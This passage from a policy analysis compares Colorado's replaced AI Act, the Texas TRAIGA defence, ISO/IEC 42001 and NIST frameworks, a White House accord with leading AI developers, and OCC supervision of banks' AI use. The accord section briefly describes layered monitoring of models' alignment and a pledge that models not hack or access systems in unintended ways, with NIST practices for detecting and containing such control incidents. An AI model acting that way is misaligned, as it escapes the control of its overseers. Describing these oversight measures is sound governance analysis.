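An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would have helped the firm only with the last of these. If the firm had learned of the gap from the Attorney General's letter, it could have lost even with the certificate.

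No firm ever used the defence. Legislators postponed the Act from February to June 2026, then in May replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027. The new law focuses on telling people about automated decisions and letting them correct errors or ask for a human review. It drops the duty to run a risk-management programme and appears to leave no role for either document. Anyone who still sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification as protection under Colorado law is probably relying on the old Act.

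Texas has kept its version. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits a short list of intentional misuses, such as developing AI to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A difference in outcomes does not by itself prove intent, so the gap between 4% and 9% would not break the law on its own.

If a firm does break it, it can escape liability by showing that it discovered the violation itself. The firm doesn't need to follow a risk-management framework if it learned of the violation from user feedback or a red-team test. If it discovered the violation through an internal review, it must also show that it "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised risk-management framework for AI. The Attorney General must give the firm 60 days to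 fix a violation before suing.

The Texas law does not name ISO/IEC 42001. A firm would argue that the standard is internationally recognised and requires risk assessments. The state could reply that ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, and that ISO and IEC publish their guidance on AI risk separately. The firm's argument seems stronger, since most of the standard's clause 6 concerns risk.

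The phrase "substantially complies" may cause more difficulty. The Generative AI Profile contains more than 200 suggested actions and tells organisations to choose among them. A court would have to decide how many a given firm needed to take, and whether it matters if the firm skipped those most relevant to the violation. A firm that recorded its reasons for each omission, as ISO/IEC 42001 requires in a statement of applicability, would be in a stronger position than one that only said it followed NIST.

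### Why a defence is weaker than a presumption

The EU's presumption of conformity helps a firm before anyone has shown that it broke the law. The American defences begin with a violation.

| | EU presumption of conformity | Colorado's 2024 defence | Texas defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it matters | Before and during any dispute | After a violation | After a violation |
| What the firm shows | It followed the cited standard | It found and cured the violation, and complied with a framework | It found the violation; after an internal review, also that it substantially complied with a framework |
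| Who must prove the rest | The authority, if it disagrees | The firm | The firm |
| Who decides which documents qualify | The European Commission | The Act and the Attorney General | The Act and the courts |

Colorado's 2024 Act also contained a presumption closer to the European model. A firm that carried out the Act's duties, including the risk-management programme, was presumed to have used reasonable care, and the Attorney General would then have needed evidence to rebut this. But the firm earned that presumption by complying with the Act, and a framework was only one measure of compliance.

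American legislators adopted existing documents as written, whereas the European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act. The American approach was quicker, and a firm that operates in several states can use one framework in all of them.

Citing NIST's guidance also gives the agency some influence over state law. Texas refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, so if NIST removes a topic, firms no longer have to cover it to qualify for the defence. The White House's instruction to cut diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF could have weakened the standard for judging a firm's care under Colorado's 2024 Act, a law against discrimination.

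### The White House accord

Federal policy for the leading developers now rests largely on a two-page agreement. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses it, and an independent committee of the board receives all their reports.

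The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own model-safety team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Finish its minimum standards for those controls, and try to convene the board committee to check that it is keeping to the accord |

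Auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies will also hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so an auditor may sign a contract without knowing what standards it will apply. For an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, by contrast, the requirements already exist when a company chooses its auditor.

The companies are to write the standards themselves. According to Mascellino, they agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. The White House describes what is due in January as "minimum internal standards for internal controls", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The word "internal" leaves open whether the six companies will share one standard or each write their own. If each writes its own, two companies could both pass their audits even though one had much weaker controls, as happened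 with the two referral firms under ISO/IEC 42001.

NIST has no announced part in writing the companies' standards. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force, and none of the officials Stan names at the December meeting comes from NIST. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force has commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, which will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The task force had 120 days from mid-October to answer its questions, so its deadline is about mid-February, after the companies' standards are due.

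NIST could still have an indirect influence. Under the accord, companies should ensure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Such behavior is close to what NIST and the security agencies call a control incident, and their ten practices from October already cover detection, containment and reporting. The companies could adopt those practices as their minimum and avoid most of January's drafting.

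The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Duball describes it as a self-regulatory framework in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Microsoft and Amazon, which both hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, did not sign the accord.

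California may give the accord more force than the White House did. If a large developer wrote in its published framework that an external auditor reviews its controls every year, but no auditor did, the state could treat the statement as false. A company that wants to keep the accord voluntary therefore has a reason to leave it out of its framework.

### Supervision without a certificate

Bank supervision is one example of how a government can oversee AI without relying on a compute threshold or a certificate. In 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, issued a framework for its bank examiners. It covers generative AI and AI agents in ordinary banking work, such as lending decisions, payments and fraud detection.

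The framework has sixteen components, including permitted use, data, outside suppliers, testing and internal audit. Examiners use them to add questions about AI to their existing supervision. They should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. If an AI system makes bad loans, for example, the OCC regards that as a credit risk. Banks also don't have to set a separate risk appetite for AI.

How closely a bank should control a system depends more on the possible consequences, how much the system can do on its own, and how much people oversee it than on its technical sophistication. For example, a simple program that can send payments of up to $50,000 without approval may need stricter controls than a leading language model that only drafts internal memos. A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would cover the language model but not the program, which someone could have written without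 any training compute.

An examiner also has powers that an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor lacks. A bank cannot refuse to show its records or replace an examiner it dislikes, and the OCC can order the bank to fix a problem. The OCC does depend on fees from banks for its income, and a bank can leave by switching to a state charter, but switching is a much bigger step than hiring another certification body.

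This kind of supervision has drawbacks. The framework gives examples rather than requirements, so two examiners may judge the same system differently. Examination findings are confidential, so customers learn even less than they would from a certificate. The OCC had examiners, legal powers and long experience of banks before AI arrived, and no federal agency is in a comparable position to supervise AI developers.

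### Federal attempts to override the states

The Trump administration objects to a patchwork of state AI laws. In December 2025 the president signed the order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considers too burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws, and asked for a proposal that Congress create a national standard to override them.

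An executive order cannot repeal a state law. To override one, the administration must persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law, or persuade Congress to pass a statute. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's 2024 Act, weeks before the legislature replaced the Act. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Congress does not appear to have passed a statute overriding state AI laws since.

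If Congress barred states from regulating frontier models without setting its own rules, the compute thresholds in California and New York would disappear, and American law would have none left. If Congress instead set a national threshold, it could assign the counting method to NIST, which no American law has yet done. When California's Department of Technology reviews the state's definition of a frontier model, SB 53 requires it to consider aligning that definition with any federal one.
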